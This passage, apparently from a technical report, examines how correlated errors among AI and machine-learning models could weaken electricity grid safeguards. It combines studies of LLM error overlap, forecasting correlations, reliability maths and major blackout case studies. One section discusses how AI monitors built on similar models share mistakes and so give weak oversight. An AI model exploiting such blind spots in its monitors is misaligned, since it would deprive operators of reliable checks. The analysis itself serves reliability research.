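Results from one specification are limited evidence, but *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) supports them with a broader test. In that study, 12 language models wrote programs for 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88 to 91 per cent, which is 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs in a vote came from one model, they achieved only 24 per cent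 of the possible gain. Rewording the request made almost no difference. This suggests that an operator who checks one AI assistant with another built on the same language model should expect little protection, even if the two have different instructions.

The overlap was greater on unusual inputs, such as the largest or smallest values a problem allowed. About 72 per cent of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance on these inputs, compared with 66 per cent on ordinary ones. The difference may be partly statistical, because there were about twice as many tests with unusual inputs, and more tests make an overlap easier to detect.

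### When two language models are both wrong

Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are usually right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. In one public set of results, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time, but the actual pairs agreed 60 per cent of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, pairs agreed 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance.

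Pairs of models from the same developer agreed slightly more often than other pairs, but accuracy had a larger effect. In the first set, sharing a developer raised a pair's rate of agreement by about 2 percentage points. The rate rose by more than 13 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Their measure extends an older formula:

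similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right on 90 per cent of questions and their mistakes are independent, they should agree on 82 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 91 per cent, they exceed that figure by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to account for which wrong answers each model prefers and how strongly. They sorted models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were.

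*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a similar result for seven language models that traded in 64 simulated market situations. Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. Seven models form only 21 pairs, so this is weak evidence by itself.

Programming seems to be an exception. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. This may be because a program can go wrong in many ways, while a multiple-choice question offers only a few tempting wrong answers. Grid operators who expect to upgrade their AI tools every year can't assume that the errors will become more or less alike.

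Forecasting questions are a little closer to grid operation because their outcomes are uncertain. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for the probability of events in 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the model's probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

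Those figures exaggerate how much the models have in common, because every model's error is calculated from the same outcomes. Suppose two forecasters independently choose probabilities at random, with an average of 50 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, for events that happen half the time. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86. Spiro has better evidence that the models share a bias. All three overestimated the chance that events would happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average.

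### Could the questions simply be hard?

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that much of the agreement between language models may arise because some questions are hard for all of them, just as students from different schools may all miss the hardest question in an exam without copying from one another. Their argument carries extra weight because Nikhil Garg also worked on Kim and colleagues' study.

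A reanalysis of the two sets of results that Kim and colleagues had used, with a few changes in the models, applied a method from educational testing. The method estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then predicts how often two models should agree if nothing else connects them. The reanalysis treated each answer option separately to allow for especially tempting wrong answers as well. Accounting for difficulty sharply reduced most of the excess agreement and made some of it slightly negative.

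Adjusting for question difficulty can also hide real similarity between models. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models looked almost unrelated, because a question they all got wrong seemed hard when there were no other models' correct answers to compare. The similarity reappeared when the researchers added models from other companies. They also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. In the larger set of results, models still clustered by developer and family, which Jo and colleagues take as a sign of some real monoculture. They could not tell whether the smaller set showed any.

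This weakens the case that language models have absorbed the same peculiar flaws. It does much less to reassure a grid operator, because a case that is hard for every model can cause a joint failure without any flaw in common. Ghanem gives the general formula for two systems:

chance that both fail = (failure rate of A × failure rate of B) + covariance

The covariance between two systems' failures is positive if the cases that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Suppose 5 per cent of days have extreme weather, and each of two forecasting tools fails on a fifth of those days and never on any other. Each tool then fails on 1 per cent of days. If the failures were unrelated, both tools would fail on one day in 10,000. Instead, both fail on 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 of days, or one in 500, even if their failures are independent given the day's weather.

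The remedy depends on why the tools make the same mistakes. If two tools have inherited the same flaw, replacing one with a competitor's helps. That may do little if every tool on the market fails in extreme weather, and operators then need better data on such weather or a larger reserve.

### What researchers have measured on electricity data

Results from exam questions may not carry over to grid models. An exam answer is either right or wrong, but a forecast that is off by 1 per cent does no harm, so shared forecast errors matter only when they are large and in the same direction. Language models also learn from much of the same public text, while an operator can train a forecasting model on its own records. Most importantly, these studies gave all the models the same questions. Neighbouring operators forecast different quantities, so they also need to know whether one model makes errors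 in several places at once. The language results apply most directly to control-room assistants, because those run on general language models.

Some of the most relevant measurements come from time-series foundation models such as TimesFM and Chronos. *Nexus* (2026) compared models of this kind in several fields, including electricity, without further training. Their errors had correlations of 0.86 to 0.94 with one another in every field, because they all extended the same past numbers into the future. The paper's own system uses language-model agents that also use text describing events. On weather and electricity data, its errors had correlations of only 0.31 to 0.51 with the foundation models' errors.

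The high figures are distorted in the same way as Spiro's, since a jump in demand that nobody could have predicted adds to every model's error. Such a jump would still leave an operator short of power, but a different model would not have prevented the shortage. But the lower correlations for the event-based forecasts suggest that some of the shared error came from using only past numbers, and that different information can reduce it.

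Solar forecasting models can also make similar errors. *An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026) compared five models, including a neural network of a type often used for images. When the test days were chosen at random, this network's errors had correlations of 0.71 to 0.74 with those of the other models. The correlations rose to between 0.81 and 0.88 when all the models forecast days later than their training data, as they would in a control room.

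Genov and colleagues run dozens of models every morning on identical weather data to forecast the next day's prices, demand, and wind and solar output in six European market zones. They also take the median of five foundation models' forecasts. Over two weeks in October and November 2026, the median had an error of 0.247 and the five models had errors of 0.251 to 0.288, on a scale where repeating last week's values gives an error of 1. The median was more accurate than any of the five models, so their mistakes can't have been identical.

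But the median improved on the individual models by only 2 to 14 per cent, whereas averaging five equally good forecasts with independent errors would cut the typical error by 55 per cent. By a rough calculation that treats the median as an average, the correlation between the models' errors was between 0.7 and 0.95. Adding a tree-based model trained on two years of the same kind of data lowered the error a little further, to 0.240.

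Separate models' errors aren't always highly correlated, and the choice of models can matter a lot. *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (2026) examined seven models of French electricity demand. Their errors were clearly less alike than those of models for weather and delivery times, and combining the models brought a far larger gain. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), which covered forecasts of COVID-19 cases, the errors of models within one family often had correlations above 0.95, while those of different families were weakly or even negatively correlated. A large set of forecasting models may therefore contain only a few distinct methods.

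No comparable correlations seem to exist for learned power-flow models. Jolotia and Pareek's tests suggest that such models have different weak points, since GridSFM performed well under the heavy loads at which GENCO and LUMINA failed. The paper on insurance models proposes an experiment that would also suit grids. Researchers would compare models that share a pre-trained component with models trained separately, keeping the data, scenarios and later calculations the same. Any extra correlation would then come from the shared component.

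### When a tenth of failures are shared

Reliability engineers have a simple way to estimate what common causes do to a set of backups. The beta factor, β, is the share of each component's failures that come from a cause affecting all the components at once. If each of n components fails with probability p, then to a close approximation:

chance that all fail = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)ⁿ

Suppose an operator has three AI tools meant to catch one another's mistakes, and each fails in one case out of 100. If their failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.01³, or once in a million cases. Now suppose all three tools share a tenth of their failures and the rest are independent. They then fail together about once in a thousand cases, because the shared failures have probability 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001, and the independent failures add only 0.009³, which is less than one in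 a million.

| Share of failures in common (β) | Two tools both fail | Three tools all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 930 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | about 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |

If the tools failed independently, adding the third would make a joint failure 100 times rarer. At a β of 10 per cent, it makes almost no difference, and a fourth or fifth would add even less. The operator would gain more from reducing β or making each tool more reliable.

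The formula assumes that a shared cause always makes every tool fail. But a heatwave might make only two out of three fail, so the formula can overstate the chance that all of them fail. It also treats each tool as either working or failed, so an operator must first decide how large a forecast error counts as a failure. A natural choice is an error larger than the reserve.

If two models' errors follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.9, then when one model forecasts too little demand by a margin it exceeds only once in 100 cases, the other does the same about 54 per cent of the time. That gives a β of about 54 per cent, not 90. At a correlation of 0.4, near the middle of the range for Nexus's event-based forecasts, β is about 9 per cent. These estimates are for ordinary conditions. Real forecast errors include more very large misses than a bell curve predicts, and if extreme weather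 causes most of those misses, the models could fail together more often.

An operator could try to estimate β from its own records by counting how often its tools made large errors on the same day. But a tool that fails on one day in 100 fails only three or four times a year, so the operator would need many years of records to tell a β of 10 per cent from a β of zero. Suppliers would probably have replaced the models several times by then.

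## How failures spread through a grid

A forecast that is wrong in ten control rooms at once leaves the grid weaker than operators believe, with less reserve or more heavily loaded lines. That alone doesn't cut off anyone's power. The damage depends on what happens when the next piece of equipment fails. Usually the failure goes no further, but occasionally it spreads until a whole country has no electricity.

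### Three lines and one overload

Suppose three identical lines carry 300 megawatts to a city, 100 on each, and each line can carry 140. If one trips, the other two have to carry 150 each. That is over their limit, so they trip too, and the city loses its supply. The three lines had 120 megawatts of unused capacity before the fault, but only 80 of that was on the other two lines, which had to take on an extra 100.

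The N-1 criterion would have prevented this by keeping the total at or below 280 megawatts, which two lines can carry. But suppose the day-ahead forecast was 270 megawatts and demand turned out to be 300. Contingency analysis would flag the problem on the day, when the operator might have no plant in the city that could start in time.

Even the original plan would fail if faults took out two lines at once, because the remaining line would have to carry all 270 megawatts, almost twice its limit. To survive the loss of any two lines, the operator would have to keep the total at or below 140 megawatts, half of what the N-1 criterion allows.

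Real lines don't usually trip the moment they exceed their limit. The extra current heats the metal, which stretches over several minutes and sags, sometimes into a tree. During those minutes operators can still reroute power or cut some demand if they know about the overload. Later in a cascade, the flows can become so large that relays disconnect lines within seconds.

### Voltage collapse, lost synchronism and hidden faults

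A grid can also fail without overloading its lines. When voltage sags, many loads keep drawing the same power, so they need more current. At 90 per cent of normal voltage, the same power takes 11 per cent more current. The reactive power that lines absorb grows with the square of the current, so it rises by about 23 per cent. This pulls the voltage down further. Some transformers automatically restore the voltage on the customers' side, which worsens the problem by restoring the customers' demand too. Past a certain point the lines can't deliver the power at any voltage, and the voltage collapses.

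A third mechanism is loss of synchronism. All the generators on an interconnection turn in step, but those in an area that exports power run at a slight angle ahead of those in an area that imports it. The flow between the two areas depends on this angle, δ:

power = maximum × sin δ

Suppose two parallel lines can together transfer at most 1,000 megawatts between two areas, and are transferring 450. The voltage angle between the areas is about 27 degrees. If one line trips, the maximum falls to 500 megawatts and the angle has to widen to 64 degrees. If the lines had been transferring 550 megawatts, the remaining line could not carry that much at any angle. The exporting generators would speed up, the importing ones would slow down, and relays would split the grid in two.

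Hidden faults in protective relays can spread any of these problems. A relay may have a wrong setting for years without consequences, until a nearby line fails and the relay disconnects a healthy one as well. Tamronglak and colleagues (1996) studied NERC's records for 1984 to 1988 and found that relays had been involved in about three-quarters of major disturbances. A forecasting model that fails only in record cold has a similar fault, since ordinary weather won't expose it.

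### North America, 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout began with tree contacts and overloads on power lines in Ohio, while two organisations were without the working software they needed to detect them.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | Inaccurate data disable the state estimator at MISO, the area's reliability coordinator |
| 13:31 | A generating unit at Eastlake, near Cleveland, shuts down |
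| 14:14 | Alarm software fails in the control room of FirstEnergy, the local utility |
| 15:05 | A 345-kilovolt line touches a tree and trips while carrying 44 per cent of its rated flow |
| 15:32 | A second line sags into a tree at 88 per cent |
| 15:41 | A third does the same at 93 per cent |
| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line trips and the wider cascade begins |
| 16:13 | The cascade is largely over |

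At MISO, an analyst corrected the data but forgot to switch the state estimator's automatic runs back on. Missing information about another line then spoiled the estimator's results again. Without a working estimator, MISO had no working contingency analysis to show which line would overload next. The estimator returned to full service at 16:04, two minutes before the wider cascade began.

FirstEnergy's operators received no new alarms after 14:14. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) found that the operators took more than 90 minutes to begin suspecting that the alarm software had failed. If they had realised earlier, they could have warned MISO and the neighbouring utilities to watch the area more closely. A backup server had taken over when the main one crashed, but it inherited the same stalled program and crashed 13 minutes later.

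Each lost line pushed more power onto the rest, and lower-voltage lines around Akron began to fail as well. The relay on the Sammis–Star line measured a very high current and a low voltage, which look much like a distant short circuit, and disconnected the line even though it had no short circuit. Shepard (2003) reported in *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* that this cut the 345-kilovolt path into northern Ohio. Power then surged around the Great Lakes by other routes, and lines and generators disconnected all the way to New York and Ontario.

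The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut off 61,800 megawatts of demand in an area with about 50 million people, according to *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003), the interim report of a joint US–Canadian task force. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Investigators later estimated that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand (less than 3 per cent of the eventual loss) around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star tripped could have prevented the wider blackout.

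MISO and FirstEnergy lost their monitoring tools on the same afternoon by coincidence. If a utility and its reliability coordinator both relied on one learned model to estimate the state of the grid, a single fault in that model could leave both without an accurate picture of the grid at the same time.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

In Spain, rising voltage disconnected three large blocks of generation in 24 seconds, after half an hour of trouble that operators thought they had under control.

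Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the final expert report, describes two episodes of oscillation. From 12:03 to 12:08, power and voltage on the peninsula oscillated 0.63 times a second. Investigators traced this to power electronics in southern Spain. From 12:19 to 12:22, large parts of the European grid swung against one another once every five seconds. Spanish and French operators damped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain.

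The remedy worked, but it raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines absorb less reactive power and can even produce it. When the oscillations pulled the voltage down, staff had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power and are switched by hand. They didn't have time to reconnect them all.

From 12:32:00, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts and absorbed less reactive power as a result. Another 208 megawatts of smaller wind and solar plants ramped down or disconnected, for reasons investigators could not establish. The net demand of local networks rose by about 317 megawatts, partly because rooftop solar panels shut off when the voltage was too high. All this happened before the first of the three large losses, when a transformer near Granada tripped at 12:32:57.

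Spain had almost no margin between the highest voltage it allowed on its grid and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. It allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in most of Europe, while generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. Plants with unsuitable protection settings, a hidden fault of the kind described above, could disconnect at even lower voltages.

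At 12:33:19 the cascade changed form when Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe. The alternating-current lines to France disconnected two seconds later. A direct-current link, which doesn't depend on synchronism, kept transferring a constant amount of power until 12:33:24.

Automatic load shedding can do harm in such a case, because disconnecting customers lightens the load on the lines, which can push a high voltage higher. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) makes this point. It also counts more than 100 manual switching actions that morning, enough to impair operators' awareness of the grid's state, and finds that the number of power plants scheduled to control voltage was the lowest of 2025. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own many of Spain's power plants, paid for the review, which focuses on the grid operator's choices. The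 expert panel also faulted the plants. Several large conventional generators met their reactive-power target less than 75 per cent of the time, and some settings appeared to be the manufacturer's defaults.

The panel's simulations showed that more reactive power in reserve could have stopped the cascade. Many commentators had called for more heavy spinning generators, but the simulations showed that these would not have kept Spain's grid synchronized with the rest of Europe's, because so many plants disconnected so quickly.

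ENTSO-E calls the blackout the first of its kind in Europe, but such blackouts may become more common. Balkan Green Energy News reports that another expert panel has since blamed overvoltage for a blackout in North Macedonia.

### Texas, February 2021: gas and electricity

A failure can also pass from the grid into another system and back. Texas, for example, burns natural gas to make much of its electricity, and many gas wells, processing plants and compressors run on electricity.

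In February 2021, Arctic air reached Texas and the states to its north and east. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) reports that gas wells froze or lost power, and that gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell to less than half its January level. Across the region, 1,045 generating units broke down, failed to start or had to reduce output, most of them more than once. Freezing caused 44 per cent of these failures, and fuel problems, mostly gas shortages, caused 31 per cent.

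In the early hours of 15 February, the frequency of the Texas grid fell dangerously low and stayed there for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine, relays would have disconnected another 17,000 megawatts of generation. ERCOT's operators stopped the fall by ordering utilities to cut off customers, and by that evening they had cut 20,000 megawatts of demand. Some of those customers were gas facilities that supplied power plants, so the cuts also reduced the supply of electricity.

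The size of this feedback depends on how much generation each cut removes. If cutting 1 megawatt of demand eventually takes away c megawatts of generation:

total cut = original shortage ÷ (1 − c)

A shortage of 10,000 megawatts leads to cuts of about 11,100 megawatts if c is 0.1, and about 14,300 if c is 0.3. These values of c are only illustrations. Exempting gas facilities from the cuts brings c close to zero and has almost no drawbacks, but the operator has to know where the facilities are.

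The neighbouring grids fared better because they could import more power. MISO imported nearly 13,000 megawatts from farther east, where the weather was milder, and passed some of it on to its western neighbour. Texas could import only slightly more than 1,000 megawatts. If the whole eastern half of the country had been equally cold, much less power would have been available to import.

More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 people died. Grid operators had known from forecasts in early February that severe cold was coming, so bad forecasting wasn't the main cause. But many plant owners had overestimated how much cold their generating units could withstand. Of the unit outages caused by freezing, 81 per cent happened at temperatures above the minimum the owners had stated. These overestimates affected hundreds of plants in the same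 week, and shared software was not the cause.

Communications are another link between systems. After the Iberian blackout, voice systems failed at power plants and local network companies, which slowed the recovery. In a well-known mathematical model from 2010, connecting two networks made both more fragile. But Korkali and colleagues (2017) simulated a power grid and its communications in more detail and found that closer links usually reduced the risk, because operators could use them to control the grid during a cascade.

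### How often large blackouts happen

Large blackouts are rare, but more common than the number of small ones would suggest. Carreras, Newman, Dobson and Poole (2004) examined 427 blackouts in North America between 1984 and 1998 and found that their sizes followed a heavy-tailed distribution, so the chance of a blackout falls only slowly as its size increases. Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009) found the same pattern in data up to 2006, with no sign that large blackouts were becoming less frequent.

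If the chance that a blackout exceeds a given size were inversely proportional to that size, one in ten blackouts larger than 300 megawatts would exceed 3,000 megawatts, and one in a hundred would exceed 30,000. If sizes above 300 megawatts instead followed an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, and exceeded 300 megawatts by an average of 300, only about one in 8,100 of these blackouts would exceed 3,000.

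In the heavy-tailed example, blackouts of 3,000 to 30,000 megawatts cause about as much total loss as the far more common blackouts of 300 to 3,000 megawatts. The record of everyday disturbances is therefore a poor guide to total damage. A shared model could make small incidents rarer for years while making a very large one more likely, and the statistics would improve until the large one happened.

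Researchers disagree about where the heavy tail comes from. One explanation is that grids drift towards their limits. Another is that the causes vary enormously in size, since a hurricane damages far more equipment than a thunderstorm and a failure near New York affects far more people than one in Wyoming. The records contain too few of the largest events to show which explanation is right.

### Three ways to model a cascade

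Dobson, Carreras, Newman and colleagues built the OPA model to test the first explanation. (The name comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the research centre PSERC and the University of Alaska.) On each simulated day, demand varies around a slowly rising average and a few lines may fail at random. The program then sets the generators' output using the DC approximation and cuts demand if necessary. Lines that reach their limits may trip, and the program recalculates until no more trip. Afterwards, simulated engineers upgrade the lines that overloaded during any blackout.

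Over simulated decades, growing demand pushes the grid towards its limits and the upgrades pull it back. It settles near a point where blackouts of every size occur, with a heavy-tailed size distribution like that of real blackouts. In the model, preventing small blackouts can lead to more large ones, because the grid gets fewer upgrades and runs closer to its limits. Better AI forecasts could have a similar effect if operators responded by holding less reserve. OPA leaves out voltage collapse, loss of synchronism and the time between one failure and the next, so it could not reproduce what happened in Spain.

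Adilson Motter and Ying-Cheng Lai published a much simpler model in 2002. It represents the grid as points joined by links, and a point's load is the number of shortest routes between other points that pass through it. Each point can carry a fixed percentage more than its original load. Removing one point changes the shortest routes, which may overload other points. Motter and Lai found that in networks with very unequal loads, removing one heavily loaded point can bring down much of the network, while removing a random point rarely does.

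Electricity spreads over all available paths, not just the shortest one, so a failure can overload a line hundreds of kilometres away and leave the one next to it unaffected. Zhou, Li and Lu (2026), in *Inductive Power Grid Cascading Failure Analysis with GRU-Gated Graph Attention*, cite earlier research in which a line's distance from the last failure did not predict whether it would fail next. Simple shortest-route models help show why a few components matter so much, but an operator who used one to choose which lines to protect could easily protect the wrong ones.

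Branching processes ignore the network altogether and count outages, much as epidemiologists count infections. Suppose k lines fail at the start and each outage causes m more on average. The next stage has k × m outages, the one after that k × m², and so on. If m is below 1, the total is:

k + km + km² + … = k ÷ (1 − m)

If m is 1 or more, the average grows without limit in theory, though in a real grid the growth stops when nothing is left to fail. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation, assuming, as is usual, that the number of further outages each outage causes follows a Poisson distribution.

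| Initial outages (k) | Further outages per outage (m) | Average total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 10 | 14 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 20 | 20 |

Correlated errors could raise both k and m. They would raise k if a shared controller or setting disconnected equipment in several places at once, as has already happened with inverters and data centres. They would raise m if a shared forecast left every area with too little reserve and lines near their limits, because each outage would then be more likely to overload other equipment. A faulty contingency tool could also raise m by failing to show overloads that operators would otherwise correct.

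Doubling k doubles the average total, while raising m from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies it by two and a half and greatly increases the chance of an extreme result. A forecast error that trips no lines itself but raises m could therefore do more harm than an error that trips two extra lines on a lightly loaded grid.

The formula treats m as constant, but Dobson's studies of outage records from a US utility found that m tends to rise as a cascade goes on, because each loss weakens the grid. A branching process also can't identify which lines will fail, so it is better for comparing levels of risk than for deciding what to do about them.

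### When the first outages are correlated

Planners often assume that initial outages are independent. *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages* (Clarfeld, Hines and colleagues, 2019) tests how much that assumption matters. It uses a model of the Polish grid with 2,896 lines and transformers and an artificial grid for the western United States with 12,706. Both can survive the loss of any single element, so the paper searches for pairs and triples whose loss would start a cascade that cuts off at least 5 per cent of demand.

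The Polish model has about 4 billion possible triples of elements, far too many to test. Clarfeld and colleagues removed 80 random elements together, which often causes a blackout. They then kept a random half that still caused one, and continued until no smaller subset did. After a million repetitions, they had found 540 dangerous pairs out of 4.2 million possible pairs, and estimated that there were about 64,000 dangerous triples.

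Next they calculated the risk, which is the probability of each combination multiplied by the megawatts it would cut off, added up over all of them. To allow for correlation they linked the lines' separate failure probabilities with a Gaussian copula, a standard method based on correlated bell curves. The correlation between two lines falls with the distance d between them:

correlation = ρ₀ × e^(−d/L)

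Here ρ₀ is the correlation between lines in the same place, and L sets how far the correlation reaches.

| Correlation at zero distance (ρ₀) | Reach (L) | Risk in Poland, compared with independent outages | Risk in the western US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 km | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.10 | 200 km | 2.9 times | 2.2 to 2.3 times |
| 0.15 | 300 km | 5.8 times | 4.3 to 4.6 times |

(The paper's text describes the Polish results as increases of 149 to 582 per cent, but its own figures show that these are ratios.)

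Even a correlation of 0.15 makes lines much more likely to fail together. Clarfeld and colleagues assumed that each line is out of service for about 0.9 hours a year, or roughly one hour in 9,600, so two lines that fail independently are hardly ever out at the same time. By a rough calculation with the same method, a correlation of 0.15 makes a given pair about 8 times as likely to fail together, and a given triple about 250 times as likely. An operator who has prepared for every dangerous pair would still miss the risk from triples. In Poland, triples accounted for less than 1 per cent of the risk when outages were independent and about 9 per cent at the highest correlation. In the western US, their share rose from between 3 and 5 per cent to between 16 and 24 per cent.

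Clarfeld and colleagues were considering storms, earthquakes and local attacks, so their correlation fades with distance. Correlation caused by a software fault need not. The lines in dangerous triples are usually farther apart than those in dangerous pairs (a median of 495 kilometres against 169 in the western US), and this distance protects a grid against a storm but not against a bad software update. For the same ρ₀, correlation caused by shared software would therefore probably raise the risk by more than the table shows.

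The result applies only to AI that can take equipment out of service, such as a controller that opens lines or disconnects batteries. A forecast error doesn't trip a line directly, so its effect is closer to a change in m. The values of ρ₀ are assumptions, and nobody has measured the equivalent for learned controllers. The simulator used the DC approximation, so it missed voltage-driven cascades. Clarfeld and colleagues expect more detailed simulators to change the numbers but not the overall pattern. That seems reasonable for overloads but less so for a blackout like Spain's.

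In the Polish model, risk often fell at very high demand, because more power came from plants near the customers and less travelled over the critical long-distance lines. Eight elements were involved in 44 per cent of the dangerous pairs. In earlier work on the same model, halving the planning limit on the three worst elements greatly reduced the risk and raised operating costs only modestly. An operator could apply such limits without knowing which shared fault to expect.

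*Quantifying the Influence of Component Failure Probability on Cascading Blackout Risk* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to estimate blackout risk under new failure probabilities by reusing one set of simulated cascades. This is faster than repeating millions of simulations for every new assumption. A cascade that becomes twice as likely under the new probabilities counts twice as much in the estimate. An operator who guessed how often a faulty shared controller would trip each line could use this method to estimate how much the controller would raise the risk of a blackout.

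### Can machine learning predict a cascade?

If software could recognise a dangerous cascade early, operators or automatic controls might have time to stop it. Researchers have trained several models to do this, almost entirely on simulated cascades.

Biswas and Naeini (2026), in *Foundation Models Meet Power Grid Topology for Cascade Prediction*, combine a language model with a graph neural network to predict the size of cascades. They simulated 30,000 cascades on each of two standard test grids, with 118 and 300 buses. Each cascade starts with two line failures, then overloaded lines trip one at a time. After four steps, the model predicts whether the cascade will end up small, medium, large or very large, where "very large" means that more than 60 per cent of the lines fail.

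The language model, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, receives the flows on every line as text, along with summary figures such as how far apart the failed lines are. The graph neural network receives the flows and the layout of the grid. A small additional network sets the weight given to each model, with a minimum of 20 per cent.

On the grids it had trained on, the combined model scored 0.94 for the smaller grid and 0.92 for the larger one on the F1 measure, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. A random forest, a much older method that averages many decision trees, also scored 0.94 on the smaller grid but only 0.79 on the larger one, so the language model was worth using only on the larger grid. On that grid, the combined model still missed about one in five of the very large cascades, which matter most, after four steps, and one in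 ten after eight.

Results were much worse on an unfamiliar grid.

| Model trained on the 118-bus grid | Accuracy on the 300-bus grid | After 1,000 labelled cases from that grid |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 68% | 71% |
| Graph neural network alone | 56% | 76% |
| Language model alone, with summary figures | 70% | 74% |
| Combined model | 72% | 83% |

Always guessing "large", the most common category on the 300-bus grid, would be right 44 per cent of the time. The combined model's 72 per cent accuracy shows that it had learned something general, but it is too low for software that might decide whether to cut off a city. Learned power-flow models also do worse on unfamiliar grids, and they too improve with local training. An operator can simulate the local cases needed to train a cascade predictor, so the effort isn't prohibitive.

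Zhou and colleagues took on an easier task, ranking lines by how likely they are to take part in cascades. They trained one model on cascades from a few grids and applied it to others without retraining. At every cut-off they tried, the model identified more of the vulnerable lines than two older ranking methods did. A planner could use such a list to decide which lines to strengthen. A mistake in the list would be far less urgent than a false alarm in the control room.

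Small changes to a grid can also make cascade predictions less accurate. *Predicting Cascading Failures in Power Systems using Machine Learning* (Pani, Bera and Samal, 2025) describes a random forest trained to predict how soon a cascade would begin to accelerate: within 100 minutes, within 1,000 minutes, or later if at all. On a 150-bus grid, the model was right in 90.6 per cent of cases, though always predicting "within 100 minutes" would have been right in about 72 per cent. When the researchers altered the grid's parameters, the model's accuracy fell to 68 per cent.

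Operators have much more time to respond in some cascades than in others. In Ohio, an hour passed between the first tree contact and the loss of Sammis–Star, so a reliable warning could have given operators time to cut the 1,500 megawatts. In Spain, once the Granada transformer had tripped, only an automatic system could have acted on a warning in time. The models of Biswas and Naeini and of Zhou and colleagues also learned from simulations in which lines fail only through overload, so neither had seen examples of rising voltage.

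## What stands between a shared model error and a blackout

Staff have several chances to correct a bad forecast before it leads to a blackout, and automatic equipment can still act if they don't. The danger of a shared model depends on how many of these safeguards rely on it. That danger differs greatly between two hypothetical cases, one with a forecasting model and one with a control model.

### Ten forecasts that are all too low

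Suppose ten operators on one interconnection use the same demand model. The day before a record-hot Thursday, the model forecasts that each operator's demand will be 12,000 megawatts at 6 p.m. Its training data contain no day that hot, and each operator's actual demand will be 12,600 megawatts. An error of 5 per cent is large but realistic, since PJM's forecast of one daily peak in the summer of 2026 was off by more. Together the ten operators will be 6,000 megawatts short, which is twice their pooled reserve of 3,000.

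On Wednesday afternoon, software schedules enough power plants to meet the forecast demand, and contingency analysis shows that the grid could survive the loss of any major element at that demand. Both calculations are correct, but they use the forecast as an input, so neither can show that the forecast is too low.

The updated forecast at 7 a.m. on Thursday is the best chance to fix the problem cheaply. The ten areas have 3,000 megawatts of idle steam plants, which need about ten hours to start. Demand is already slightly above forecast, so the model's forecast for the evening rises a little. It can't rise enough if the model treats every temperature above the old record alike, as a standard tree model does. If the areas used ten different models, at least one operator would probably have a much higher forecast and might warn the others. Here all ten corrections are similarly small, and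 nobody orders the steam plants to start.

By 2 p.m., demand is far above what every control room forecast. Staff can see this from a meter reading, no matter how bad the model is. They correct the forecast by hand and start every available gas turbine, which adds 1,500 megawatts, but they do so seven hours later than they would have with an accurate forecast.

Sharing a model weakens help from neighbours more than any other safeguard. The pooled reserve could cover a 600-megawatt shortfall at one operator five times over, but at 4 p.m. all ten operators need it. The connecting lines could bring in 2,000 megawatts from the next grid, but it is hot there too, and that grid can spare only 500. Using ten different models would not have prevented all of this, because the heat affects every area.

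The operators then use 1,800 megawatts of reserve and keep back 1,200, the size of the largest generating unit. Factories with contracts for such days reduce their electricity use, and the public responds to appeals to do the same. To cover the last 800 megawatts, the operators order utilities to cut power to neighbourhoods in rotation.

| Step | Megawatts found | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage at 6 p.m. before any action | | 6,000 |
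| Gas turbines | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| Imports from the next grid | 500 | 4,000 |
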